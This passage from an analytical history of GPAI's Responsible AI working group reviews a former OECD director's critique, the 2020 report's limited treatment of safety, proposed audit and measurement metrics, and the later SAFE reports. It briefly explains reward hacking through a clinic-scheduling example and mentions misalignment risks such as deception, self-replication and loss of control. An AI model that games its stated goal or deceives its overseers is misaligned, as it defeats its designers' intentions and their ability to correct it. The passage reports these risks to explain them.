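Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD director, gave a frank assessment in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). He argued that GPAI had suffered from three problems:

- The centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw all the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of it.
- Contributions were minimal, voluntary or in kind, which led to frequent staff turnover. Wyckoff thought that a new international body needed at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.
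- Experts expected to help make policy, while several governments wanted only practical tools for implementing it.

He wrote that the confusion over GPAI's purpose led to frustration among experts and "a dearth of useful outputs". He considered GPAI's most demonstrable success to be its growth from 15 founding members to 29.

Wyckoff was not a neutral observer. He contrasted GPAI's record with the OECD's "proven track record" and welcomed the merger as a solution to all three problems. His criticisms apply only partly to the Responsible AI group. Its co-chairs knew from the start that they were expected to produce practical projects, and the Steering Committee and Council helped choose those projects. The social media project drew heavily on New Zealand, so the work was not only French and Canadian.

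The complaint about outputs is harder to dismiss. Much of what the group had produced by 2022 was advice to governments, and its most practical proposal, the social media experiment, had not yet taken place. Wyckoff gave no figures to show that GPAI's work was little used, but the group's annual reports contained none to show otherwise. The group could have collected such figures by following the study's recommendation on impact assessment, which it had passed over in 2020.

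GPAI does not appear to have replied to Wyckoff directly. The closest it came was a statement from its Council meeting of February 2026, which reported that ministers had stressed GPAI's "growing relevance and influence" (GPAI, 2026). Their evidence was that more countries wanted to join, with Malta and Saudi Arabia the latest to do so. Wyckoff had already granted that GPAI was good at attracting members, but he doubted the value of what it produced.

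## What the report said about safety and trustworthiness

In 2020, the working group wrote very little about safety. The word "safety" appears twice in its report, once in a list of metrics for the proposed governance committee and once in a quotation about the OECD AI Principles. The Future Society went further in the commissioned study, proposing ways to measure how AI systems behave and to trace who is responsible when they fail. Neither document mentions catastrophic risk or the possibility that people could lose control of AI.

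### What the governance committee was supposed to do

The committee's main job would have been to work on certifying, assessing and auditing AI systems. The group did not define these terms, but they usually mean the following:

- In certification, an outside body checks a system against published criteria and vouches for it if it passes.
- In an assessment, developers or outside experts work out what could go wrong, often before anyone uses the system.
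- In an audit, an independent examiner inspects a system and its records to see whether it works as its operators claim.

The group listed six metrics for judging a system: accountability, transparency, safety, fairness, respect for human rights and promotion of equity. These are aims rather than measures. To measure the safety of a self-driving car, for example, the group would have had to choose something to count, such as injuries per million kilometres, and decide how many were too many.

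In their blog post that September, Bengio and Chatila had also listed robustness, a system's ability to keep working under unusual conditions or attack. The group left it out in November without explanation. This may have been just an edit, since The Future Society kept robustness in its own description of the committee.

The committee would review and refine existing mechanisms, such as risk assessment methods and procedures for deciding what an audit should cover, and promote them to GPAI's governments. It could also sponsor research into the tools needed to put accepted principles into practice. The Future Society wanted it to be as independent as a scientific advisory body.

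There was plenty of work for such a committee. IEEE's certification programme, one of the 30 shortlisted initiatives, had about 200 criteria each for transparency, accountability and reducing bias, and was developing more for privacy. The study's profile of the programme mentions none for safety. The Japanese team behind the guidelines on machine learning quality had to start from zero because experts did not agree on how to assure the quality of AI software. Some members of the working group could have helped with this, including a specialist in formal verification.

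The working group as a whole also promised to coordinate closely with the OECD's expert group on trustworthy AI, known as ONE TAI. ONE TAI was already collecting practical guidance on the OECD AI Principles, including standards, certifications, risk management approaches and software tools, so its work overlapped heavily with the committee's. The working group did not specify how the two bodies would divide the work. They were linked through the working group's observers, who included Karine Perset of the OECD and Adam Murray of the OECD's network of AI experts.

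### Measuring how a system behaves

The Future Society made its most technical safety proposals in its recommendation for an international measurement system. It wanted GPAI's governments to agree on metrics at three levels.

| Level | Proposed metrics | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system alone, before deployment | Fairness, explainability, expected behaviour, avoidance of "corner solutions", safe exploration, energy use, size and variety of the training data | To compare the risks of different systems and reward those that serve the public |
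| The application in use | Extent of human intervention, number of people affected, costs and benefits of failure and adoption | To compare risks to people's safety and rights |
| The ultimate impact | Measures including the 231 SDG indicators | To help decide whether to use the system at scale |

The study does not define "corner solutions". In economics and mathematical optimisation, the term means an answer at the edge of what the rules allow, such as spending the whole budget on one thing.

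Suppose a clinic has 100 hours of doctors' time a week and uses an AI system to plan appointments, with the goal of seeing as many patients as possible. A routine check-up takes 15 minutes and a complex case takes an hour. If the system gives *x* hours to complex cases, the clinic sees 4(100 − *x*) + *x* = 400 − 3*x* patients. This is highest when *x* is zero, so the system books 400 check-ups and turns away every complex case. The calculation is correct, but the goal doesn't account for the importance of treating complex cases.

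The clinic could try to fix this by counting each complex case as five patients. The score then becomes 4(100 − *x*) + 5*x*, or 400 + *x*, which is highest when *x* is 100, so the system refuses all check-ups. A firm rule, such as reserving at least 30 hours for each kind of appointment, would work better, but someone has to foresee the problem to write the rule. AI safety researchers study closely related failures under the name "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its stated goal in a way its designers did not want.

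Safe exploration concerns systems that learn by trial and error, which have to try actions whose results they cannot yet predict. A film recommender can do this safely because a bad guess does little harm, but a system that runs a power grid can't be allowed to cause blackouts while it learns. The proposed metric would measure how dangerous the learning process could be.

The metrics for applications are useful because the same software can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Face recognition that is wrong once in 1,000 searches is good enough for sorting holiday photos. If the police ran 50,000 searches a year and detained everyone the software picked out, the same error rate would lead to about 50 wrongful detentions. An officer who checked each match first could prevent many of them.

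These were good things to measure, but The Future Society did not propose a formula, test or threshold for any of them. Expected behaviour is probably the hardest to measure, because testers can only check situations they have thought of, and a system that passes every test may still fail in a new situation. The Future Society suggested that a task force of members coordinate drafting an agreement. The working group did not adopt the recommendation, which belonged to the one area for action it did not take up.

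### Accountability and high-stakes decisions

The Future Society made two further proposals in its brief for the governance committee. The first was that developers and operators should make responsibility traceable, so that after a failure investigators could tell whether the cause was bad luck, negligence or malice, and whether the developer, the operator or a criminal was responsible. This would probably require detailed records of who changed a system, what data it received and what it did.

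The Future Society added that the burden of transparency should be proportionate to a system's economic impact. This protects small companies from excessive paperwork, but economic impact is a poor measure of danger. A free program that a few hospitals use to set drug doses may have almost no economic impact and still kill someone. The study's own metrics for the consequences of failure would have been a better basis for setting the burden.

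The second proposal was to judge AI in high-stakes decisions by the quality of the final decision as well as the accuracy of the tool. A less accurate tool can lead to better decisions if it gives reasons for its suggestions. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right in 95% of cases but gives no reasons, so doctors accept whatever it suggests and 95% of their diagnoses are right. Another tool is right in only 90% of cases, but its explanations let doctors catch seven out of ten mistakes. If they never overrule a correct suggestion, 97% of their diagnoses are right.

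This is a sensible standard, though it can be hard to apply. A bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The proposal also assumes that a person makes the final decision with help from AI, so it offers less guidance on systems that act on their own.

### Safety work on the shortlist

None of the 23 indicators used to score initiatives was specifically about safety. The closest was alignment with the OECD AI Principles as a whole, so an initiative could score well without doing any safety work. Two of the 30 shortlisted initiatives dealt with safety at length. In its profiles of both, The Future Society recorded a disagreement about long-term risks.

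The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 guidelines from a 2017 conference in California organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. By late 2020, 1,677 AI and robotics researchers and 3,662 other people had signed them. The principles cover research, ethics and longer-term issues, including a call to plan against catastrophic or existential risks, though the study's profile does not mention this call.

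The profile describes the principles as "unusual or even unique" in addressing some longer-term issues, which other sets of principles left aside or "even actively avoided". As a result, according to the profile, some "extremely crucial" issues were put off indefinitely. This may be the institute's own view, because many of the shortlisted initiatives supplied information for their profiles. The study's purpose was to identify gaps, and The Future Society considered this one important enough to print, but none of its nine recommendations addressed it.

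The other initiative was the Partnership on AI's programme on safety-critical AI, which began in 2016. It develops norms and technical practices for areas where failures or misuse could do serious harm, and its first priorities were healthcare, finance and autonomous vehicles. It had also advised companies on advanced language models and on detecting deepfakes. The study lists difficulties the programme faced, including incentives in academic research and commercial development, and "internal factions" in the AI community over near-term and long-term concerns. The working group could have been a good place to discuss that division, since its members and observers included people from several sides.

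### Why catastrophic risk was missing

In GPAI's working group report, the co-chairs acknowledged that AI could harm individuals and communities if people developed or used it in "careless or devious ways". This wording covers negligence and deliberate misuse, but not clearly a system whose developers took care and still gave it the wrong goal or could not correct it once it was running. The study's brief reference to corner solutions comes closer to that problem but does not suggest that the consequences could be catastrophic.

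Neither document explains the omission. The group's mandate is probably part of the reason because it tied the work to the SDGs, though it did not exclude the subject.

The deadline is a weaker explanation. Eight weeks was too short for a serious analysis of long-term risk, but the group could have listed it in a sentence among the topics for later years, as it did with peace and hunger.

The state of AI in 2020 probably mattered more. GPT-3, the best-known language model that year, wrote fluent text but could not reliably complete long tasks, and many researchers thought human-level AI was far off. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades.

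Bengio then moved much of his work to safety. He chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, written by 100 AI experts, including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. That year he also launched LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI designs. His change of mind makes the omission easier to understand, but the concern was not new in 2020. The Asilomar principles were three years old, and Stuart Russell, one of the group's observers, had already written a book about keeping AI under human control.

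### What happened to the committee's task

GPAI still listed the governance committee in November 2021, but it had no project and no named leaders or members. The plan for 2022 included no work on certification or general audits.

Parts of the task reappeared in other projects. The social media team proposed experiments that were a kind of audit, since they would measure how a platform's algorithm affected its users. According to the OECD's page on the working group, by December 2024 its experts had also studied how governments can make their own algorithms more transparent and how responsible AI systems can expand to new places without, for example, amplifying bias. These projects dealt with accountability, transparency and fairness more than with safety.

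GPAI's main work on safety came from outside the 2020 plan. In October 2023, the G7 leaders called for projects with GPAI on the safety of generative AI. GPAI responded with Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), a project run by its new Tokyo centre. *SAFE Project*, a page by NICT, the Japanese research institute that hosts the centre, describes three steps: identifying safety initiatives, assessing and coordinating them, and presenting solutions to governments.

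SAFE had even less time than the working group had in 2020. The Tokyo centre selected 18 experts from a pool of about 400, held the first full meeting in October 2024 and ended the project's work that December. The experts' two reports came out in 2025.

The closer match to the governance committee's task is the report by Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025), *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models*. They reviewed how developers, researchers and government AI safety institutes test large language models. The methods included:

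- studying a model's internal processes to understand how it reaches its outputs
- auditing its data, training and operating environment
- diagnosing its failures systematically
- attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses

They also called for certification in areas such as healthcare, finance and autonomous vehicles, and discussed shutdown mechanisms for high-risk systems. Alistair Knott, from the working group's social media project, was one of the authors.

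Cortés and colleagues found that technologists, regulators and policymakers still used words such as "safety" and "explainability" differently, which made cooperation harder. The Future Society had recommended a common taxonomy in 2020 to solve this problem.

Catastrophic risk was central to the other report, *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025), which began with the danger of human extinction. It cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which almost 58% saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. One of its categories of risk was misalignment, meaning that an AI system's behaviour does not match human values or intentions. This category included deception, self-replication and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, helped pay for the work.

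Their main product was an online database of about 80 articles that connected risks to possible solutions. This improved on the 2020 catalogue because it made risks without solutions easy to see. But Hodes and Corruble mostly listed solutions without fully evaluating how well they worked, so SAFE made limited progress on its second step. The published report also still has a placeholder where the database's web address should be, a sign of haste.

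GPAI's experts had now written about most of the safety questions missing in 2020. Both reports carry a notice that GPAI and OECD members did not approve them, because the experts had planned the work before the merger. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai has since expanded the mapping into a project called Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness, according to *AI safety solutions mapping*, a post on the OECD's website.
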